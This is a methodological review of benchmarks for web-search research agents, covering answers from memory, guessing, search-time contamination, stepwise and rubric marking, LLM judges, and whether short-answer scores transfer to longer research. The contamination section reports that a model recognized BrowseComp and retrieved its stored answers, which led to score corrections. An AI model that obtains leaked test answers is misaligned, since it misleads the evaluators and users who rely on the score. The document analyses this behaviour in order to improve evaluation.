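The simplest test for memory is to ask the same questions with no search tool. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) did this with 3,869 questions from its benchmarks. A DeepSeek model got 36.7% right by exact match, and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B to write final answers from the evidence their search agents collected, because a model that could already answer the questions from memory would hide the quality of that evidence. Some of Qwen3-32B's correct answers could still have come from memory.

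Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested whether agents could answer from memory by giving them false documents. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes a new document for each query, and controlled whether the documents were true. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from each of HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system answered at least 10% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, scores fell almost to zero.

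Closed-book runs showed the same pattern. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should also report a closed-book score. The same advice makes sense for the other tests built from Wikipedia.

On the full BrowseComp, o1 scored 9.9% without browsing. Newer models may remember more, but closed-book scores for them seem to be rare.

A closed-book test also doesn't detect all the help an agent gets from memory. An agent may have a hunch about the answer, search for that answer, and find a page that confirms it. *LiveBrowseComp* asks in its subtitle whether search agents are "just verifying what they already know", and it makes this harder by using facts from the past 90 days.

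Two agents can also reach similar scores with very different amounts of help from their tools. Sun and colleagues tested models on three sets of questions about images, with and without tools for searching and examining images. The tools raised GPT-5's average score from 50.5% to 51.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's from 22.6% to 47.9%. GPT-5 refused some questions on privacy grounds, which may have limited its gain.

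### Guesses from partial clues

BrowseComp gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a missing one, so a guess can only help. Suppose an agent answers 80% of the questions through research and narrows each of the others to four equally likely candidates. If it guesses, its expected score is

80% + 20% × 1/4 = 85%.

Some harnesses ask the agent for a guess when it reaches its context limit. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent to stop searching and give the answer it considers most likely, or "no candidate" if the evidence is insufficient. This is reasonable in a product that tells the user how uncertain the answer is, but a benchmark score doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the agent found through research.

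BrowseComp agents must state their confidence in their answers, which could help to identify guesses, but only if that confidence is accurate. On BrowseComp-Plus with neural search, Chen, Ma and colleagues measured a calibration error of 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. A right answer that GPT-5 gave with 20% confidence was therefore probably a guess, but GPT-4.1's stated confidence is of little use for identifying guesses.

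A benchmark could also deduct marks for wrong answers. With a penalty of one-third of a mark, a guess among four equally likely candidates gains nothing on average, because 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0. Rousseau and colleagues instead give credit for declining to answer when the documents are poor. They define *ρ* as the share of documents that are trustworthy, multiplied by the share that are relevant and the share that are true. An agent that declines, or that searches until its budget runs out, scores 1 − *ρ*. A wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1, so a lucky guess still gets full marks. Testers also need to control the quality of the documents, which they can't do on the live web.

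### Leaked answers

An agent searching the live web may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the mildest level, search results show only the name of a benchmark or a question's identifier. At the next, a page gives context about the question that narrows the search. At the worst, a page states the answer and the agent only has to copy it. One search can involve more than one level.

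In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a model had sometimes recognized BrowseComp and obtained its stored answers. That month it also corrected two models' scores, because an improved detection program had found cases that the earlier one missed. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and set-up | Newly flagged answers | Old score | Corrected score |
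|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Anthropic marked the single agents' flagged answers wrong. For the team of Opus agents, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 questions, and the team got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. The rerun gives a better estimate of what the agents can do without the leak, although 11 questions are a very small sample and some of the three failures could be due to chance.

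These corrections are small, but they don't measure the full effect of leakage. They exclude cases that the earlier program had already caught and any that both programs missed. A stronger test would run the whole benchmark with and without the leaking pages.

A fixed corpus such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps agents away from newly leaked pages, but it can't remove answers that a model saw in training.

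### A right answer at the end of a faulty chain

An agent may also be right because an unreliable source happened to be right. In one part of *DeepStress*, the documents were true but appeared to come from websites known for false or misleading content. The small agent Search-R1 answered between 78% and 80% of the questions correctly, however many of its sources looked unreliable. GPT-5-mini at high effort was more cautious, using up its search budget without answering in 32% of runs when every source looked reliable and in 63% when none did. A benchmark that marks only final answers would reward Search-R1 for ignoring how unreliable its sources looked.

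Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, mark the steps as well as the answer. They wrote 102 questions that require evidence from images, maps, videos or documents as well as text. Each has a short answer and a list of the intermediate conclusions needed to reach it, 12.1 on average. Let *y* be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let *a*₁ to *a*ₘ record in the same way whether the response correctly states each of the *m* conclusions. The strict mark is

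*y* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₘ.

The strict mark is zero if any listed conclusion is missing or wrong. For the Kelsby library, the listed conclusions might be that Edwin Sorley designed the lighthouse, that he was born in Kelsby, and that the town's first public library opened on 4 May 1894. The agent that named Arkle would get the ordinary mark but not the strict one.

Guo and colleagues tested 25 systems. The table shows five of them.

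| System | Web search | Right final answer | Right answer and every conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| o3 | Yes | 34.3% | 15.7% |
| o3 Deep Research | Yes | 32.4% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Yes | 22.5% | 21.6% |

Strict marking puts Perplexity's system ahead of o3 Deep Research, because Perplexity's system loses only one of its 23 right answers while o3 Deep Research loses 13 of 33. But the lead is only two questions, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily (14% to 29% for Perplexity's system and 12% to 27% for o3 Deep Research).

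o3 Deep Research may also have reasoned correctly for those 13 answers. Guo and colleagues sent each system the question and its image, with no system prompt telling it to report intermediate conclusions, so an agent that did all the research but answered briefly would fail the strict test. Over all 102 questions, o3 Deep Research correctly stated 56% of the conclusions and Perplexity's system 43%, which suggests that Perplexity's smaller drop doesn't come from following the evidence better.

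A response can pass the strict test without any web research. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no search tool but scored higher than o3 Deep Research on both measures, so it must have relied on the image, its memory and its own reasoning. The comparison is slightly unfair to the research systems, which received a link to each image while Gemini received the image itself. Guo and colleagues say that their measures don't establish whether a conclusion came from retrieved evidence.

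An LLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, marks both the final answers and the intermediate conclusions. Guo and colleagues compared its marks with the combined verdict of ten other models, but not with human marks. It matched the combined verdict on 97.1% of final answers but only 86.6% of conclusions. The strict mark multiplies the marks for individual conclusions together, so one wrong rejection fails the whole response. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct conclusions, independently of one another, a perfect response with 12 conclusions would fail about 22% of the time.

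### Retrieving and citing the evidence

A record of the agent's searches is better evidence of research than the agent's own account. In BrowseComp-Plus, people have labeled the documents that support each answer, so a grader can check the record against them. Chen, Ma and colleagues measured the share of those documents that each agent retrieved, and the share of its citations that pointed to one of them. These measurements are for models from 2025 with neural search.

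| Model | Right answers | Evidence documents retrieved | Citations to evidence documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 35.3% | 64.9% |

Models that retrieved more of the evidence generally answered more questions correctly. But Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were less than one percentage point apart in accuracy, although Opus retrieved 14 points more of the evidence. GPT-4.1 may have made better use of what it found, or it may have relied more on memory. The averages don't show which, because a question has about six evidence documents and one of them may be enough to answer it.

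Citations don't reliably show how an agent found its answer. An agent can remember an answer, search for a page that supports it, and cite that page. Some answers have no citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to cite 41.5% of the evidence documents while retrieving 35.3%, which is impossible if both averages cover the same questions. The citation average probably leaves out the many answers it gave without citations.

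### Using the evidence

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at whether agents find the evidence and whether they then use it. They ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same harness and search tool. They focused on gold documents, the ones from which a reader can get the final answer.

| Agent | Right answers | Gold documents retrieved | Median searches per question |
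|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

The best agent searched least and the worst searched most, so a long search record is not a sign of good research. Failed searches also ran about two to three times as long as successful ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents often keep searching because they haven't found the answer. This seems more likely than the extra searching causing the failure.

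The paper's most useful comparison covers 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. On these questions, an agent could rarely succeed through memory or guessing alone. Some of the correct answers in the 2.2% may have come from pages that nobody had labeled as gold.

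The comparison can't show how the successful agents found the document. An agent that remembers the answer can search for it by name and still count as having retrieved the evidence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate search skill from prior knowledge that guides the search.

Failures can also be divided into those where the agent never retrieved a gold document and those where it retrieved one but still failed. For five of the six agents, most failures were of the first kind. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which had already retrieved a gold document in 52% of its failures, or about 76% if runs without an answer are excluded. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same as Kimi, but more of its failures came from never retrieving a gold document. Better searching would therefore help DeepSeek more than Kimi, which needs to make better use of what it finds.

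Some of these apparent failures to use evidence may be due to the search tool, which showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. An agent could retrieve a gold document without seeing the passage that mattered. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that for about 13% of the questions, none of the gold documents has the answer in its opening part.

Format could be another cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared wrong answers with the reference answers as strings, and classed nearly 20% of Kimi's wrong answers as differing only in form or presentation. They suggest that cleaning up the text would recover roughly that share, which is probably too optimistic. By their measure, "14 May 1894" is about 95% similar to "4 May 1894", so it would count as a trivial difference although the date is wrong. They also used an LLM judge to score the answers, and it should already have accepted most harmless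 differences.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the study on the live web, with four agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. Because the live web has no labeled documents, an LLM judge decided whether each agent had gathered enough evidence. Accuracy again rose with the evidence gathered and had little to do with the number of searches. Four agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the pattern isn't limited to a fixed corpus.

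### Does it matter how the agent got the answer?

Users often want the right answer and don't care how the agent got it. For a single lookup, that is a good reason to accept an answer from memory. Someone who asks when the Kelsby library opened gains nothing from 20 searches if the model can already give the correct date. Answering from memory is faster and takes less compute, and human experts do it too. The user may still want a source, because a remembered answer and an invented one can look alike.

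A company or researcher can't rely on the score to predict how an agent will handle questions whose answers nobody has stored. For example, a historian might want the opening dates of 40 village libraries, which appear only in scattered newspaper reports. A model can't recall this list because nobody has compiled it, and leaked test answers won't help. If a question asks where a designer was born, an agent that mistakes the contractor for the designer will usually name the wrong town, because the two are rarely born in the same place.

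A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *m* be the share of test questions that an agent can answer from memory or a leak, and *q* its success rate on the rest. Its score is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*, so *q* = (*s* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

Suppose two agents both score 70%. If one already has the answers to 10% of the questions, it succeeds on 67% of the questions it has to research. If the other already has the answers to 60%, it succeeds on only 25% of those it has to research. A buyer who looked only at the score would expect them to do equally well on the historian's list.

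The formula assumes that an agent never loses an answer it already knew when it searches, which isn't always true. On one of the image question sets in *TOOLSMITH*, GPT-5 scored 53.7% without tools and 52.0% with them. The questions a model can't answer from memory may also be harder than the rest, so *q* would underestimate its success on a typical new question. Marks for each question, with and without search, would show which answers the agent gained by searching and which it lost. The closed-book run takes little compute, since the agent doesn't search or read any pages.

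## Do short-answer scores carry over to longer research tasks?

A high short-answer score is weak evidence that an agent can do longer research. Few studies have tested the same agents on both kinds of task, and their results conflict. Tests of longer research also use different scoring methods, which account for some of the gap between an agent's scores on the two kinds of task.

### What a single short answer leaves untested

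An agent can stop searching on a BrowseComp question once it has found the one answer that fits. An agent collecting the opening dates of village libraries for a historian needs a complete list, so after finding 40 libraries it has to judge whether a forty-first exists. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

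The historian also needs to know how reliable each date is. The Kelsby question makes an agent choose between 1892 and 1894, but the reply "4 May 1894" doesn't show how it chose or that the sources conflict. For some villages, no reliable source may give a date, and the most useful reply is then to say so. A benchmark in which every question has an answer never rewards that reply. It also doesn't test whether an agent can order a long report and emphasize the right points, which its readers depend on.

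### Lists and tables

When the answer is a set of items, scorers usually measure precision, recall and F1 as in token F1, but count whole items instead of words. Precision is the share of submitted items that are right, and recall is the share of the reference set that the agent submitted. For example, if a question asks which towns in a county had a public library by 1900 and the reference set has ten towns, each correct town the agent submits adds 10 percentage points to recall.

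| Agent's list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exactly the right set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 right | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| 8 right, 4 wrong | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | No |
| 10 right, 1 wrong | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | No |

Adding four wrong towns lowered the second agent's score by 16 points. The last agent found every town but scored lower than the first, which missed two. All four agents would score zero under a rule that accepts only the exact set.

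DeepSearchQA has 900 questions, some with a single answer and others with a set. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each submitted item means the same as an item in the reference set. Gupta and colleagues report both F1 and the share of answers that were exactly right. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had the highest F1, 81.9%, but gave exactly the right answer to only 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3%, it found every correct item but also included wrong ones. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort ranked above Gemini 3 Pro on exactly right answers (59.4% against 56.6%) but below it on F1 (73.2% against 76.9%).

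A list also needs a rule for duplicates, because an agent could otherwise earn credit twice by submitting the same library under two names. In Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark for collecting large amounts of structured information, the scorer opens the pages an agent submits, converts names to a standard form and removes duplicates before it judges the entries. If the scorer fails, the software records an error instead of a zero, so the failure doesn't lower the agent's score.

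In *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents fill in whole tables. One of the 200 tasks is to list every concert a singer gave over 15 years, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, and the reference table has 533 rows. The scorer first matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key column, here the date, and then applies a separate rule to each column. Dates, tour names and countries need an exact match after clean-up, while an LLM judge compares cities and venues, which have more variant names. This combines strict and tolerant marking sensibly, because the task's author can decide in which columns a difference in form is harmless.

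The scorer is much stricter about the table's format, and gives zero to any response it can't parse as a single table with the right columns. Wong and colleagues had planned to test commercial deep research products, but many returned long reports with several tables, so the team tested the ordinary web-browsing modes of three assistants instead.

The main score counts a task only if every cell is right. The best system in 2025 achieved this on 5.1% of tasks, and people working alone achieved it on 20% of a 20-task sample. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the automatic marks matched human ones 98% of the time, but 198 of the 200 tables have at least 100 cells. If the scorer wrongly rejected 2% of right cells, independently of one another, a perfect table of 100 cells would pass only about 13% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since the 2% disagreement also includes wrong cells marked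 right, and a judge's mistakes tend to cluster in a few columns. Still, scoring errors may explain part of the low success rate.

F1 over cells is more informative here. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026), a service that provides access to many models, reported a best score of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is slightly above the 82.4% that people scored on the 20-task sample. Agents still lose more marks for missing entries than for wrong ones. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) compares six ways of organizing a search on WideSearch. The best beat its nearest rival by 5.5 points in recall but only 0.1 in precision.

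Some newer tests combine these lists with multi-hop search. In *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), agents have to collect many items and reason through several steps to find each one.

### Answers with sources

Some answers change too often for a benchmark to store. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 130 tasks, such as finding five white pieces of furniture from one shop for a total of $200 to $600. Because prices and stock change, each task comes with a rubric, a list of things to check, instead of a reference answer.

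The rubric is a tree whose leaves are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a wardrobe is white and whether the cited page shows the stated price. An LLM extracts each claim and its source from the answer, then compares the claim with the page. Unlike in BrowseComp, a right answer can therefore lose marks if it lacks a working source.

Each branch above is either critical or non-critical. The score *s* of a point in the tree depends on the points directly below it:

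- *s* = 0 if any critical point below it scores less than 1.
- *s* = the average of the non-critical points, if every critical point scores 1.
- *s* = 1 if all the points below it are critical and all score 1.

In the furniture task, the budget is critical but the five individual pieces are not. If three pieces pass and the total is within budget, the answer scores 0.6. If the total is $650, which is over budget, the answer scores 0 even if all five pieces pass. Every check on a single piece is critical, so a wardrobe with three doors scores 0 even if its color and price are right. The tree shows these choices about strictness, so a reader who disagrees can see which one to change.

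OpenAI's Deep Research product scored highest of the AI systems, averaging 0.54 with a perfect score on 28% of tasks. People averaged 0.79 on a sample of 30 tasks and were perfect on 54%. Longer answers didn't help much. Gemini Deep Research wrote about 3,400 words per answer and averaged 0.45, while OpenAI's product wrote about 560. These are 2025 systems, and current ones would probably do better.

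To test the judge, Gou and colleagues had a person repeat 720 of its checks. The two disagreed on 35. A developer of the judging programs reviewed those cases and attributed 27 to errors by the person, seven to errors by the judge and one to conflicting sources, which gives the judge an accuracy of 99%. However, reviewing only the disagreements misses any check that both got wrong, as does the "discrepancy analysis" that medical researchers advise against. With an average of 34 checks per task, even a 1% error rate would affect many tasks.

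### Figures the agent has to work out

In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask for figures that often don't appear on any page. Each of the 100 tasks is a grid of eight companies or similar entities and eight questions about them. The answer to one question in eight is a published number. Most of the others need a calculation, a forecast or a choice between conflicting sources. For some cells, the right answer is that the figure is not available.

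A fixed rule marks each of the 64 cells. These are the default rules:

| Reference answer | Full mark | Half mark |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | Within 10%, or within 2 points for a percentage | Right sign and direction, but too far off |
| A range | Covers at least 80% of the reference range and explains the method | Covers 30% to 80%, or gives no method |
| Not available | Says so and gives a reason | Gives a wide range and explains the method |

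An agent that invents an exact figure when none is available gets zero. This rewards an honest "not available", which BrowseComp can't do. But the rule for ranges measures how much of the reference range the agent's range covers, without limiting how wide the agent's range can be. If the reference is 6% to 9%, "0% to 100%" with a method would get full marks, while "7%" would get zero because the rule treats it as a range of zero width. Some cells have stricter rules that may prevent this.

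Xie and colleagues rejected having an LLM judge give each response one overall score, because such scores can vary noticeably between judge models and can't be traced to particular evidence. They also rejected marking a whole task as pass or fail, since most or all agents would fail every task. They still use an LLM, GPT-5.5, to apply the rules to each cell. On a sample of 200 cells, its marks agreed with those of two people with a kappa of 0.82.

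Marking by cell also lets readers check the arithmetic, which a single overall score would hide. In one published example, the reference answer doesn't match the listed inputs. The task is to find a carmaker's gross profit per vehicle, and the reference is 38,200 yuan. The inputs are 602 billion yuan of revenue from cars, a margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million vehicles, which give about 28,500. GPT-5.5 got only half a mark because it used the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan. With the listed margin and vehicle count, that mistake gives about 36,800, which is within 10% of the reference and would earn the full mark. Either the reference or one of the inputs must be wrong.

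The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, scored 33.4%. Two people classified 500 of the failed cells and attributed only 12% to 14% to not finding an available source. Far more involved a faulty calculation, false precision or an unexplained choice between sources. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, five out of six agents failed mostly because they never retrieved a page with the answer. The nine models also struggled with simple lookups. On cells that ask only for a published number, they averaged 32.8%, just 6.7 points more than on those that need a calculation. Xie and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that retrieval is "not the bottleneck".

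### Reports

A tolerant scorer can check the fact in a short answer and ignore the wording. It can't treat a report the same way, because a report's organization and emphasis are part of what the reader needs. But a scorer that rewards organization and emphasis may accept a polished report that doesn't answer the question.

In DeepResearch Bench, agents write long reports to answer research questions designed by experts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 200 of these reports, which people had already rated, along with 640 research reports in Word format and several other kinds of long text. For reports, a judge was correct if it ranked two answers to the same question in the same order as the experts. For long worked solutions, it had to determine whether the final answer was right. The table gives the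 average accuracy of the eight judges.

| Material | Judge alone | With a rubric | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers of long solutions | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench reports | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Reports in Word format | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |

A reference helps a lot when the judge is checking one final answer. It helps much less with a report, because two good reports can differ in almost every sentence. A rubric helps more with reports, but even with one, the judges put nearly three in ten pairs from DeepResearch Bench in the wrong order. The results for the Word reports look worse than guessing, but exact ties count as a third outcome, so guessing may be right less than 50% of the time.

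A judge can be too tolerant of a long report that barely addresses the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report contained about 12,000 tokens of general background and only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A short-answer scorer can't make quite this mistake, because it checks for a specific answer, which the background doesn't contain.

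Dividing a report into small yes-or-no questions brings the marking closer to short-answer matching. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared two-level and three-level marks on 3,695 rubric judgments, and all three judges agreed better with people with two levels. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and three LLMs marked 4,052 rubric items. The LLMs agreed with the analysts 84.8% of the time, more than the analysts agreed with one another (81.1%). The benchmark keeps only the items on which the LLMs were unanimous. This makes the marks more consistent, but it could remove the questions that need the most judgment, such as whether a report weighed its sources well.

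Other work also shows the advantage of checkable questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same LLM judges and people marked the same answers by different criteria. Agreement between the LLM judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on the most verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective ones.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. A report benchmark that claims agreement with people should therefore say who those people were.

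### Evidence of transfer

The best test of transfer would run many agents with the same tools on a short-answer benchmark and a report benchmark, then calculate the correlation. Evidence of this kind is thin. Separate studies do overlap on a few models, however. These three from 2025 have scores on both BrowseComp-Plus, with neural search, and WideSearch, as single agents:

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, right answers | WideSearch, F1 over cells | WideSearch, perfect tables |
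|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 52.6% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 51.0% | 1.5% |

The three models rank in the same order on perfect tables as on short answers. By F1 over cells, Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher than o3, though it trails o3 by 27 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Whether the evidence suggests that short-answer scores carry over therefore depends on whether the scorer gives partial credit. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the two studies used different search tools and possibly different reasoning settings.

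More recently, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same on BrowseComp-Plus, but on DeepWeb-Bench Kimi scored 16.8% and DeepSeek 28.7%. A possible reason the scores didn't carry over is Kimi's difficulty in using the evidence it retrieved, which would lower its score more on a test where most cells need further work after the search. But the harnesses differed here too, and the one for DeepWeb-Bench may have suited Kimi badly.

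Training experiments could show more, because researchers can change what an agent is trained on and keep the rest fixed. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general web search, then on science and finance. The model averaged 49.3% over ten benchmarks, against 39.6% for the best earlier open research agent. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, 57.8% on a finance search test and 39.0% on a scientific research test.

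The average kept rising as the model trained on science and finance, with some gains on benchmarks outside its training domains. This suggests that research skills carry over between subjects to some extent. It doesn't show that practice on short answers improves reports, because the training included other kinds of research task. The later gains could also come partly from more training of any kind. Training a control model on web search questions for the same extra time would help separate this effect from transfer between subjects.

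Chen, Faria and colleagues themselves argue that the usual training questions, with short answers about people and things, don't readily extend to research in other fields. The first version, *DR Tulu* (2025), instead rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model using rubrics that evolved during training. To test transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on short answers and another on rubrics, with the same tools and amount of computing, then have people compare their reports.

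Measuring the correlation between short-answer scores and scores on longer research tasks would take less work. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) already tests agents on WideSearch and seven ordinary question-answering sets. If developers added a report benchmark and published each agent's results on all of them, other researchers could combine the results to calculate the correlation.
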